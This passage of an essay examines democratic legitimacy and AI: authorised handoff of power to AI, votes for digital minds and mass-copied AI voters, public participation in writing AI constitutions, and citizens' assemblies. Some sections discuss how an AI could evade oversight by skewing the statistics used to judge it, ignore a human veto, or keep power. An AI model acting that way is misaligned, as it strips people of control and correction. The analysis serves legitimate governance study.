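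*One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving each citizen an AI agent that would vote on every bill according to that citizen's preferences. Citizens would keep equal votes and, in principle, control of the decisions. But if all the agents ran on one company's model, citizens would be placing a great deal of trust in it, because a hidden flaw could change the result of every vote.

Bentham's Bulldog's alignment condition is mainly about trust, while aptitude and intelligence are mainly about decisions. Even a perfectly honest and obedient AI could be so reckless, or have aims so different from ours, that we shouldn't let it decide.

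### What authorisation would require

An authorised handoff might look exactly like an AI takeover the day after it happens, so the difference has to lie in how the AI came to power. Bentham's Bulldog thinks handoff could happen gradually, much as power passes from one generation to the next without anyone choosing it. He expects some steps, such as giving AIs control of the legal system, would still need an explicit decision.

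By then, refusing might no longer be practical. Rost describes how legislatures could delegate one area after another because the AI had done well in the previous one. Each vote would be democratic, but nobody would have voted for the overall result.

People can therefore authorise the transfer only by deciding on it as a whole, while they can still refuse. Under the all-affected principle, people outside the country that built the AI would take part. Everyone would need to know which powers they were giving up and what would happen if they said no. Neither the AI nor its developer should run the campaign, because an AI that was better than any human at persuasion might win consent to almost anything. The six conditions concern the AI's qualities, not the agreement of the people it would govern.

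Even a unanimous vote would not settle the matter for the voters' grandchildren. Generations do bind their successors through constitutions and public debt, but the successors can amend a constitution. One generation can reasonably authorise a handoff that the next can end, but it has no comparable right to authorise a permanent one. In its summary, Forethought asks whether humans should instead "tie ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Ulysses bound only himself, and only for a short stretch of sea, whereas a permanent handoff would bind later generations too.

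In an emergency, the Senate of the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator for at most six months, with a mandate to preserve the constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the system worked because a dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans and lived among people who could punish him. An AI with an overwhelming advantage might give up power only if it wanted to.

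Bentham's Bulldog also favours a legal process for taking control back, at least if the handoff comes early. One reader posted an AI's objection that no legal process could compel vastly more intelligent AIs that already ran the infrastructure. The objection is right once people have handed over trust, but if they have handed over only decisions, a vote to end the arrangement can still have force, provided that enough people remember how to govern. For example, a country might have nobody able to write a budget after leaving the task to AI for thirty years.

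He replies that leaving power with humans isn't obviously safer, since humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. But people who keep control can still hand it over later, and once they do, they need the AI's cooperation to get it back.

### Would humans lose their say?

His boldest answer to the charge that handing the largest decisions to AI disenfranchises humans is that refusing to do so would disenfranchise far more minds. He expects almost all future minds to be digital. If they deserve votes and there are enough of them, humans can stay in control only by denying them the vote.

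Digital minds could have a serious claim to vote. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI, Emma, with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. She is subject to the law but cannot vote, own property or freely sign contracts, and her developer stops her from forming political views in case they annoy customers. The paper concludes that this treatment plausibly wrongs her.

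*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) argues that an AI could qualify for full political rights without feeling anything. It starts from Rawls's view that a person, for political purposes, is anyone with the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of what is worth pursuing in life. On this view, we could settle an AI's political status without a test for consciousness.

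However, they don't think current systems have these two capacities, and they expect future systems to have them only if developers deliberately build them in. A society that doesn't want digital persons to outvote it can therefore avoid the essay's dilemma by not mass-producing them, without taking away anyone's vote.

A society could also protect digital minds without giving them the vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sees a case for letting them own property, make contracts and sue humans, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital minds more legitimate power. Letting digital minds vote is also different from letting one wise AI rule, since billions of other digital minds would then have no more say than humans did.

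Another of his replies is that humans could keep the solar system and let AI decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider a similar bargain that gives 99.99% of resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wanted to maximise total welfare would get about 99.99% of what they wanted, because digital minds could turn resources into welfare so efficiently. Humans might get more than 90% of what they wanted, because total wealth would be so large that 0.01% of it would still make them very rich.

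The bargain looks attractive, but it has to last once humans are the weaker party. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it, then ask whether designing minds to consent is wrong. It is wrong if we treat their consent as evidence of legitimacy. A government that altered embryos so that the children would grow up to support it could not cite their votes as proof of its right to rule. Keeping the solar system also gives people no say over distant places, though some would care very much whether digital minds were suffering there.

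### Does knowing better give a right to rule?

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that participation may matter only because it leads to good decisions. We elect representatives instead of deciding everything ourselves, and few people object to denying children the vote. He argues that AI rule could benefit billions of beings for every human who lost a say, citing Bostrom's estimate that digital minds could outnumber humans by a quadrillion to one.

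Children get the vote when they grow up, though, and voters can dismiss their representatives. A permanent handoff would keep humans in the position of children. The calculation about numbers resembles the one some successionists use, because a large enough imagined population would justify overriding anybody. He is right that one person's vote matters less than preventing a war that would destroy a continent, but in that example we know what we get in return for the vote.

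Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know better therefore have authority over others. A doctor may know better than you what you should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to control your diet. Dahl's case against rule by a class of wise guardians rested partly on the observation that no group had ever shown the necessary knowledge and virtue. Rost points out that a superintelligence might have the knowledge, so the case against letting it rule has to rest on something other than a lack of knowledge.

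One answer draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks people are unfree whenever someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power goes unused. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, and so would be people under a benevolent AI that nobody could overrule. A sympathetic reader of the essay replied that most people already have almost no influence over their governments, and that they might have more control over their own lives under a good AI ruler. They might, but they could do nothing if the AI changed for the worse.

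Raz's theory is more favourable to AI rule, because it lets people accept an authority on its record without following its reasoning. Central banks have roughly this kind of authority. Few legislators could reproduce a bank's forecasts, but they can see the inflation rate, question the governor and appoint a new one. If one check fails, the others can still work. Rost argues that with an AI far more capable than its overseers, the checks would fail together, because each relies on the overseers' ability to judge the AI's performance. The AI could also influence the statistics they used to judge it.

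Rost applies six tests to an AI that has a limited mandate and at least tries to fulfil it, and finds structural failures on four. Better design might fix two of these failures. Courts could stop the AI's mandate from growing, and several AIs could check one another so that society didn't depend on a single system. The other two failures are that citizens could not follow the AI's reasons or effectively contest its decisions, and fixing these would need new political theory.

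One objection is that a ruler cleverer than everyone else will always fail democratic standards. Rost answers that existing unelected bodies get mixed results on these standards, and that central banks do fairly well on accountability. This shows that an unelected body can meet the standards, but not that they suit a superhuman one. The verdict on AI rule would also be less negative if the AI could explain its decisions in terms people understood.

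### A billion copies of one voter

*Ideas wanted*, an online post about democracy among uploaded human minds, raises the question of what happens to "one person, one vote" when a person can be copied repeatedly. Suppose a country with 300 million human voters gives every digital mind a vote, and a company then makes a billion copies of one AI system. If everyone votes, the copies cast 1 billion of the 1.3 billion votes, or 77%, and can outvote the humans even if all the humans agree.

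A much smaller number would usually be enough. If humans split 55% to 45%, the margin is 30 million votes, so 30 million and one copies voting with the losing side would reverse the result. If running a copy on polling day cost a dollar, buying the election would cost about $30 million.

Readers of the essay raised this danger, noting that companies and states can rewrite an AI's values in a way they cannot rewrite a citizen's. Bentham's Bulldog replied that AIs under such control would not be virtuous, so he would not hand them power. But if digital minds have a right to vote because they are persons, they can't lose it by failing a test of virtue. If he makes virtue a condition of ruling, as the six conditions do, he can't also rely on an equal right to vote to bring AIs to power.

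A majority vote among a billion identical copies of an AI system would be no more accurate than one copy. In the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority is more accurate than a single voter because independent voters make different mistakes. If the system is right 60% of the time and every copy gives the same answer, the vote is also right 60% of the time.

Even the number of voters might be unclear. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that artificial persons could split into many duplicates and merge again. An AI could therefore become a billion voters for an election and merge back into one afterwards. They conclude that a society with artificial persons would have to rethink what its members owe one another, and that simply extending human rights to AI would not work.

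### Quotas, lineages and a human veto

The table compares one vote per mind with three remedies, assuming that everyone votes. The quota reserves two-thirds of the votes for humans. Under the lineage rule, all copies of one original share a single vote.

| Rule | Humans' share of votes | Copies' share of votes | Weight of one copy's vote (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 23% | 77% | 1 |
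| Fixed quota | 67% | 33% | 0.15 |
| One vote per lineage | Almost 100% | One vote in 300,000,001 | One billionth |
| One vote per mind, with a human veto | 23%, plus the power to block | 77% | 1 |

A fixed quota makes copying pointless, because new copies only dilute the votes of existing ones. But copies that vote as a bloc can still dominate. With a third of the votes, they need the support of just over a quarter of humans to win. Even with only 10%, they could reverse a 55–45 split among humans. The quota also gives persons unequal votes, as federations do when they give small and large states the same number of votes. And somebody has to choose the quota, which brings back the boundary problem.

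Giving each lineage one vote would protect humans much better than giving each copy one. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who duplicates herself might have to share her voting power with her duplicates. If she made nine copies, she and each copy would have a tenth of a vote. They think this could be fair to digital minds because humans would probably accept similar rules if they could copy themselves.

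The rule becomes less fair as copies diverge. After twenty years, one copy might be a nurse and another a miner, with only their origin in common. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) warns that copies sharing one allotment would be underrepresented unless they merged, which might resemble a death sentence for those who wanted separate lives. Giving copies their own votes once they had diverged would solve this but restore the incentive to make copies. A company could also evade the rule by training millions of slightly different systems and calling each one an original. The government would then have to limit the creation of new minds, which would restrict the reproductive freedom of any AI systems that were persons.

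Under a human veto, every mind votes, but a result takes effect only if a majority of humans also accepts it. Humans could then stop the billion copies from abolishing humans' rights, but they could also block reforms that digital minds badly needed. For example, if the law let owners delete digital minds, half the humans could keep it in force even if everyone else voted to repeal it.

Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison works when everyone agrees on the aim and only skill matters. But a patient may refuse an operation that the best surgeon recommends, because it is her body. A veto limited to human survival, the places where humans live and the transfer of power itself would be more like the patient's refusal, and it would leave digital minds free to run most of their own affairs.

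Even a limited veto would slow down decisions in an emergency. Letting the AI act first and giving humans a month to reverse its decision would help only if the decision was reversible. Humans would also need to be able to enforce the veto. If they had already entrusted these decisions to the AI, it could ignore the veto.

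## Asking the public to help write an AI model's rules

AI companies write rules for how their models should behave, and those rules shape the answers a large part of humanity receives. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reports that ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Anthropic calls its rules for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. Since 2022, these two companies and Meta have asked members of the public how their products should behave, but none promised in advance to do what the public said.

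### How 1,000 Americans wrote a constitution

In the most thorough experiment, run in 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit called the Collective Intelligence Project had ordinary Americans supply the principles for training an AI model. They used Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic had introduced the year before. In this method, a developer writes principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". An AI model then compares pairs of responses and picks the one that fits a principle better, and the model being trained learns to produce responses like those picked. Anthropic's staff had written Claude's principles themselves, drawing partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of using the public's principles instead.

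A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which its tools did not cover. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They thought the filter would not distort the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then. But about 42% had not, and AI affects them too.

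Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They did not discuss the statements. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution, and participants had to vote on 30 before adding their own. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Moderators kept only 275 statements. Most of their criteria were uncontroversial, such as removing duplicates, nonsense and abuse. They also removed ideas that a constitution could not put into practice, including the idea that AI should report illegal activity. This was reasonable because the model had no way to report anything, but whether AI should inform on its users is one of the more important questions the public could have answered.

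The researchers then looked for groups of people who voted alike. A statistical method called principal components analysis placed participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, and a clustering algorithm divided the map into two groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These figures add up to 1,094, although the paper gives the number of participants as 1,002.) Each statement received a score called group-aware consensus, which is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other:

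GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. If everyone in the larger group agrees but only 60% of the smaller group does, it scores 1.00 × 0.60, or 0.60. In both cases 86% of all participants agree, but the cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would enter the constitution.

Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They chose this cut-off because they thought training was more likely to work if the two documents were of similar length, not because of any view about how much agreement a rule needs. They then merged overlapping statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became the instruction to choose the most respectful response.

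*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that this process still involves a kind of majority rule. The score protects a minority only if the clustering algorithm identifies it as a group. If a tenth of each group objected strongly to a statement, the statement would still score 0.81 and pass. The result also depends on the number of groups. With four groups instead of two, a statement with 90% support in every group would score only 0.66 and fail.

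Bachmann and colleagues similarly complain that the process provides no formal guarantees. They suggest treating it as an election in which the candidates are values and the winners make up the constitution. Some voting rules guarantee that if a tenth of the voters support the same values, they get about a tenth of the winners. That would be fairer to minorities, but the constitution might then contain contradictory principles, and somebody would have to decide which took priority. The 2023 experiment left such conflicts to the model.

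### What the public's constitution changed

About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour where Anthropic's forbade bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps.

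| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The public's constitution therefore made the model less biased without making it noticeably less capable. The reduction was relatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. On another test, the two models' scores differed by 22 Elo points, enough for one to win about 53% of direct comparisons. The paper calls this score "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in a table, so it is hard to tell which model did better.

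The models also answered some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other model declined to answer. On political questions, the public's model more often declined to give an opinion. As a result, its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans' political views, from very liberal to very conservative. This isn't very surprising, because people who want a chatbot to be impartial aren't asking it to share their opinions.

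None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such models follow specific principles. If a model ignored a principle that 95% of participants supported, the experiment might not have revealed it.

Anthropic trained only a research model on the full public constitution. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3 describes the clause as encouraging respect for disability rights.

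### More people, but not more power

In 2016 Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. No such election has taken place. Later efforts by OpenAI and its competitors have been more like market research or academic experiments.

The table lists the main exercises from 2022 to 2025, apart from Anthropic's 2023 experiment. The figures for Meta's forums and Anthropic's interviews come from Landemore, who campaigns for public participation and advised OpenAI's grant programme.

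| Exercise | Participants | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's first Community Forum (2022) | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Discussed harassment in virtual reality in small online groups |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants (2023) | Ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | Built and tested ways of consulting the public |
| Meta's forums on generative AI (2023 and 2024) | More than 1,000 people each time | Discussed topics such as chatbots' openness with users and data retention |
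| OpenAI's collective alignment survey (2025) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked AI responses and explained their choices |
| Anthropic's interviews (2025) | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Told an AI interviewer how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for |

OpenAI gave each of the ten teams the $100,000 promised in its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023). Some of their results, reported in OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), suggest caution about treating a consultation as the view of the whole public. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. Some found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI than other people. One team always had a small group of participants who thought it was wrong to stop AI from answering certain questions, and who strongly disliked the results of majority voting.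 The same team still produced guidelines, including on vaccines, that more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported.

OpenAI then set up a Collective Alignment team, which ran the 2025 survey. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of several sensitive prompts. An AI model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement may not come from the Spec, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

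Researchers and an AI model turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It admits it never showed participants the final proposals, so they could not say whether it had understood their views. The survey also included only people who could read English, and about a third of them lived in the United States.

Anthropic's interviews reached about 80 times as many people as its 2023 experiment, but participants did not write or vote on any rules. They were also all Claude users, so the interviews left out people who avoid AI because they dislike it. A company can learn a great deal about its customers this way, but the customers gain no more control over the product than they would from an ordinary customer survey.

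### The constitution of January 2026

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Landemore says a small internal team wrote it with input from Claude and a few outside experts, but not from the public. The 2023 experiment had not become Anthropic's usual way of writing rules.

In its new constitution, Anthropic tells Claude not to help any person or group seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. Anthropic reasons that people who tried to seize power in the past needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate. AI could remove this check by doing their work, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as they might have done. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone gained it through a process widely seen as fair, whether others can still check or undo it, and whether it is exercised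 openly.

Anthropic wrote these tests to recognise coups and rigged elections, but they are also a good way to examine its own power over Claude, though it would be unfair to treat a company's product rules as the same kind of thing. Anthropic does well on openness because anyone can read the constitution. It does less well on checks because users can complain or leave but cannot change the text. On process, Anthropic argues that existing laws and norms make it the body responsible for Claude, and doesn't claim that the public chose it or that it is especially wise. This is a good reason for Claude not to pick a different overseer, but it isn't a reason to exclude the public from writing the constitution.

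### Grading two of the exercises

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale called Democracy Levels, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. It measures how much power over a particular kind of decision an organisation has transferred to a democratic process.

| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| L0 | The organisation decides alone. |
| L1 | A democratic process informs the organisation, which chooses when to hold it, what it is about and how to interpret the result. |
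| L2 | The process produces complete rules, which take effect unless the organisation changes or vetoes them by a method fixed in advance. |
| L3 | The result is binding, provided that it is feasible and within the agreed topic. |
| L4 | Binding processes start automatically when a condition is met, such as the release of a new model. |
| L5 | Democratic bodies, with checks on one another, also decide when and how to hold such processes. |

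Ovadya and colleagues think Collective Constitutional AI arguably reached L1. Anthropic decided to run the experiment and chose its topic. The participants wrote and voted on statements, but the researchers decided how to turn these into principles, and Anthropic was free to ignore the result. If Anthropic had announced beforehand how it would select and edit the statements, and on what grounds it could reject them, the experiment could have been L2. A binding commitment to adopt the constitution could have made it L3.

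OpenAI's 2025 survey also belongs at L1, though it was further from L2. OpenAI selected the prompts and generated the responses. Participants ranked the responses and explained their rankings, but OpenAI's staff and models wrote the proposed rules, so the public never gave the company a finished rule to accept or veto. Yet this survey may have affected more people than the 2023 experiment, because OpenAI said it would put some of the changes into the Spec that guides its products.

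The January 2026 constitution would be L0 on Landemore's account, since consulting a few experts is not a democratic process.

A high level doesn't guarantee that a process is democratic in other ways. Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Oversight Board at L4 for its binding decisions about individual posts on Meta's platforms, but its members are not a representative sample of any population. The framework also includes other criteria, such as whether participants are representative, well informed and able to deliberate, and whether the organisation can bind itself. It would be unwise to make the result of the 2023 experiment binding without first improving the process, because participants had neither discussed their statements nor seen examples of how a model might apply them.

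### What else the public could decide

Writing principles is one of several points at which people outside a company could influence a model. Bachmann and colleagues identify eight:

- whether to authorise the system for a particular use at all
- which data to collect, use and exclude
- who labels the data, and what to do when labellers disagree
- which model architecture to use, given its energy use and how easily people can explain its behaviour
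- what training should reward, and how to balance aims such as accuracy, safety and cost
- which values to use in fine-tuning and alignment
- whether the finished system meets the conditions for release
- which sources and principles should guide it once it is in use

Few voters could choose between model architectures, but they could set a limit on energy use and let engineers choose among the designs that meet it. They could also set the maximum failure rate on a safety test for a model to be released. Suppose five people would accept rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%. Bachmann and colleagues suggest procedures based on the median, which here is 3%. The person who would accept 10% could not raise the limit by asking for 50%, so nobody gains much by exaggerating.

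AI companies have consulted the public mainly on values and product behaviour. They have not consulted it on whether to release models or on the pace of development, which caused much argument in 2026. OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra if its internal tests were accurate, but no outsider had helped decide what the model had to do to pass them.

Ovadya and colleagues think the case for a public decision is strongest when a choice substantially affects third parties who can't easily opt out. The public's constitution asked for the friendliest response, but that doesn't need a public decision, because users who prefer a blunt chatbot could have one. The case is stronger for deciding publicly whether a model should help someone design a pathogen, because a person who never uses AI could die as a result.

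### A council of 100 citizens

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a way to give public choices real force without requiring every company to follow them. The US government would create a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected citizens, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions for AI models. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public could submit constitutions for consideration, though a public submission would need 100,000 signatures.

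The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would analyse the candidate constitutions and test models trained on them. If advances in AI made a chosen constitution inadequate, the centre could reconvene the Council and suggest amendments. The next Council could keep, amend or replace the three constitutions.

Companies would have to train their models on one of these constitutions to qualify for federal contracts. They could refuse and give up the contracts, but Frazier expects few would. He also thinks large firms and other customers would come to prefer models that met the government's standard.

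Frazier reports that Dario Amodei has suggested that democratic institutions could shape AI constitutions, but Frazier doubts that current legislatures have the capacity to do it. The Council would have more time than Congress to study the subject. Its members would not need campaign donations, and no party could choose them.

The federal government already uses its purchasing power to influence models' values. *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026) describes an executive order that directs agencies to consider truth-seeking and ideological neutrality when they select AI. The process is therefore already political, and the Council would let a cross-section of citizens make some of the choices that presidents and officials make now.

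On the Democracy Levels scale, the Council would come close to L3 for federal purchasing, because companies would have to accept at least one of the three constitutions to win federal contracts. It would have less power elsewhere, because companies could still sell other models to the public and use models trained on entirely different rules inside their own laboratories. People outside the United States would have no say, even if the Council's choices governed the models they used.

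The outcome would also depend heavily on who writes the candidate constitutions, because the Council would select from them rather than draft its own. Three leading companies could each submit the document they already use, and if the Council chose all three, nothing would change. The route for public submissions makes this less likely, but an established campaign group could collect 100,000 signatures much more easily than a few concerned nurses could. Letting the Council amend the first set of constitutions, as later Councils could, would solve part of the problem.

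A model may also fail to follow its constitution. A separate proposal by Frazier and Reddie would test what models do. Randomly selected panels would consider hypothetical cases, such as a difficult legal dispute, and the government would favor models whose conclusions and reasons resembled the panels'. Panels on technical subjects would first hear from experts. Frazier and Reddie admit that companies might train their models to imitate the public, including its mistakes, so the cases would be kept secret until the test. They also accept that the public has no single view on subjects such as abortion, and that a model should represent the competing views fairly in those cases.

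### Can a company ask the question and ignore the answer?

The main criticism of these exercises is that companies choose what to ask and can do what they like with the answers. Frazier warns of "participation washing", in which consultation becomes a token gesture. A company could ask thousands of people how polite its chatbot should be, advertise the result as democratic, and still decide alone whether to build something that might kill them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their own work could do harm by distracting people from public input into how AI companies are run.

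The evidence from 2023 is a partial answer. The public's constitution changed how a model behaved, so public participation in training can affect the result. The model also did about as well as the company's own on tests of ability, which undermines the excuse that public input would make a model less capable. Landemore goes further, citing the model's lower bias as evidence that public input can make a model better.

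That may be true, but it is a weak basis for a right to take part. Anthropic could have written a principle about disability without asking anyone, and if its staff later wrote a constitution that scored better on every test, better results would be a reason to leave the job to them. Lafont's objection to defending democracy by its results applies here too. People who live under a model's rules have a claim to influence them, even if the rules they would write are no better than the company's.

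Companies have a good reason to keep some control. Participants in OpenAI's survey judged responses one prompt at a time. They might have approved of erotica without considering how to protect children, or of political messages without considering what would happen if someone sent millions of them. OpenAI's reviewers did consider these risks. Requiring the company to adopt every popular answer could have been dangerous.

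This justifies only a limited veto. Before the survey, OpenAI could have stated its grounds for rejecting a proposal, such as a risk to children or a technical obstacle. It could then have shown participants the finished proposals, adopted the ones they approved unless it had grounds for a veto, and published a reason for each veto. That would have been an L2 process that still let OpenAI block a dangerous rule.

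Even this would leave the company in charge of the agenda. Facebook once let its users vote on some of its policies, but the experiment failed because of low turnout, according to Frazier. A randomly selected panel avoids that problem because its members can be paid to attend. The panel could also choose some of its own topics. If its members wanted to discuss whether a company should release its next model, the company would have to answer them or publicly explain why it refused.

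## A global citizens' assembly on AI

A company that consults the public keeps control of the questions and can ignore the answers. Some political theorists would instead use a citizens' assembly, a body chosen by lottery (a method called sortition) that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations or decisions. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices by lot, and many countries still pick jurors this way. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for applying sortition to AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*.

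In 2021, the Global Assembly brought together 100 people from around the world to discuss climate change. Its record is the best evidence on how a global assembly on AI might go.

### Choosing 100 people from the whole world

Nobody has a list of everyone alive, so the organisers, a group of NGOs and foundations, used a NASA database of population density to draw 100 points on the globe, with crowded areas more likely to come up. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, they then found a community organisation near each point, such as a library, a sports club or a faith group. Each organisation looked for four to six willing people, mostly by knocking on doors and talking to strangers in the street. A second lottery picked the 100 members from the resulting pool of 675, using quotas for gender, age, education and views on climate change.

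The quotas worked well, as figures from Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, show.

| Group | Target | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 49.6% | 50% |
| Never went to school, or left before age 12 | 32.5% | 32% |
| Left school at 20 or later | 16.0% | 21% |
| Aged 60 or over | 18.1% | 17% |
| Do not think climate change is a global crisis | 33.1% | 32% |

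About 70% of the members earned $10 a day or less, according to UNA-UK, which was probably true of few, if any, other bodies at UN conferences. However, the age targets left out children under 15, who make up about a quarter of humanity.

Recruitment was less random than the table suggests. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between a member and the local recruiter, but some recruiters approached friends, or relatives of acquaintances, often with good reason. Covid lockdowns ruled out door-knocking in many places, a recruiter in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers, and in authoritarian countries it was hard to invite a random person to a political event. People who already knew a civic organisation therefore had a better chance of getting in, and quotas for age or schooling can't correct for that.

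### Sixty-eight hours online

The members spent 68 hours together over 11 weeks, mostly in online groups of four to six. Everyone received $600, but taking part was much harder for some people than for others. One woman in South America rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to the next village to join the calls, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

The organisers worked in English, and 64% of the members needed a translator. Translators sometimes reduced a long story to one sentence. A South Asian member who understood Hindi noticed that another woman's translator was giving opinions the woman had not expressed. The woman herself and the English speakers in her group might not have known.

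A committee of nine experts chose the question, which was how to tackle climate change and ecological damage fairly and effectively. The committee also oversaw the information booklet and chose the speakers, most of whom appeared in recorded videos. Assembly members had one plenary session to question experts. Curato and colleagues found that the members learned a great deal but deliberated less, because many treated the facilitators as teachers and each other as classmates.

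The committee concentrated on what governments could do within five years. The members hardly discussed adapting to climate change, which matters most in poor countries, and did not question whether economic growth was compatible with a safe climate. Nobody denied that climate change was real, although about a third had told recruiters that it was not a crisis. Curato and colleagues suspect that the choice of evidence partly explains this.

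An assembly on AI would be easier to steer than one on climate, because climate scientists agree on the main facts, while AI researchers disagree about whether superintelligence is likely to kill everyone. A committee that asked how humanity could share the benefits of superintelligence fairly would be assuming that somebody should build it, and one that asked how to prevent extinction would push members towards a ban. As a safeguard, a supporter and an opponent of faster development could each choose half the witnesses, and members could add questions and recall any witness whose answer they doubted. Curato and colleagues recommend opening up the agenda and keeping experts available to the small groups.

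They also criticise how the organisers governed themselves. No independent board handled complaints, and about 60% of the central group came from richer countries, although 85% of the members came from poorer ones.

### What happened to the declaration

By the end of October the members had approved a declaration by majority vote. Some of them, including workers from India, China and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, read it out at the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow on 1 November. The declaration called on governments and people everywhere to limit warming to 1.5°C, as *Global Assembly demands climate action* (2021) reports. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had praised the assembly in October. The members then followed the negotiations, amended their text and approved a final version in December.

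No government had promised to respond. Curato and colleagues conclude that the assembly drew attention to a new way of making decisions and led members to act on climate change in their own lives, but struggled to influence negotiations or policy. By the time delegates heard the declaration, the summit had begun and their governments had prepared their positions.

Curato, one of the evaluators, chaired one of the project's advisory committees, and her university centre was a founding partner. If anything, these ties make the evaluators' criticisms more believable. But they mainly interviewed disadvantaged members, so the typical member may have had an easier time than the woman on the motorbike.

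### The arithmetic of representing humanity

The Global Assembly's *People’s Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth* describes the members as selected "to represent the interests of the citizens". But according to the evaluation's glossary, each member represented only themselves, though together they approximated a sample of humanity.

The world has roughly 8.2 billion people, so 100 seats means one for every 82 million. If a country has a share *p* of the world's population and a lottery fills *n* seats, the chance that the country gets none is

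(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Country's population | Chance of no member, 100 seats | Chance of no member, 1,000 seats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 99% | 89% |
| 10 million | 89% | 30% |
| 82 million | 37% | Less than 0.01% |

About half the UN's member states have fewer than 10 million people. The assembly would need about 2,500 members to give a country of 10 million a 95% chance of at least one seat. The organisers of the 2021 assembly hope to hold one with 1,000.

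In 2021 the 100 points drawn by lottery fell in 49 countries and territories. Japan and Mexico, each with more than 120 million people, had no member, while Singapore, with fewer than six million, had one. The lottery worked properly, but a country of Japan's size would still get no member in about one draw in five.

Whether this matters depends on what the assembly claims. If it claims to speak for every nation, it fails with 100 seats and would still fail with 1,000. If it claims only that its members hold opinions in roughly the same proportions as humanity, their countries don't matter much, as long as the draw is fair. But even a fair draw can misrepresent opinion by chance, especially in a small assembly. Suppose 55% of humanity would support a slowdown in AI development. In a randomly chosen assembly of 100, there is an 18% chance that supporters would lack a majority. With 1,000 members,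 the chance is less than one in a thousand. An assembly of 100 could therefore show that nearly everybody objects to something, but it shouldn't settle a close question by a single vote.

Even if an assembly's members perfectly represent humanity at the start, they are no longer typical after weeks of hearing evidence. Their verdict is a guess at what humanity would think if everyone had heard the same witnesses, which is useful to know but different from what humanity thinks now.

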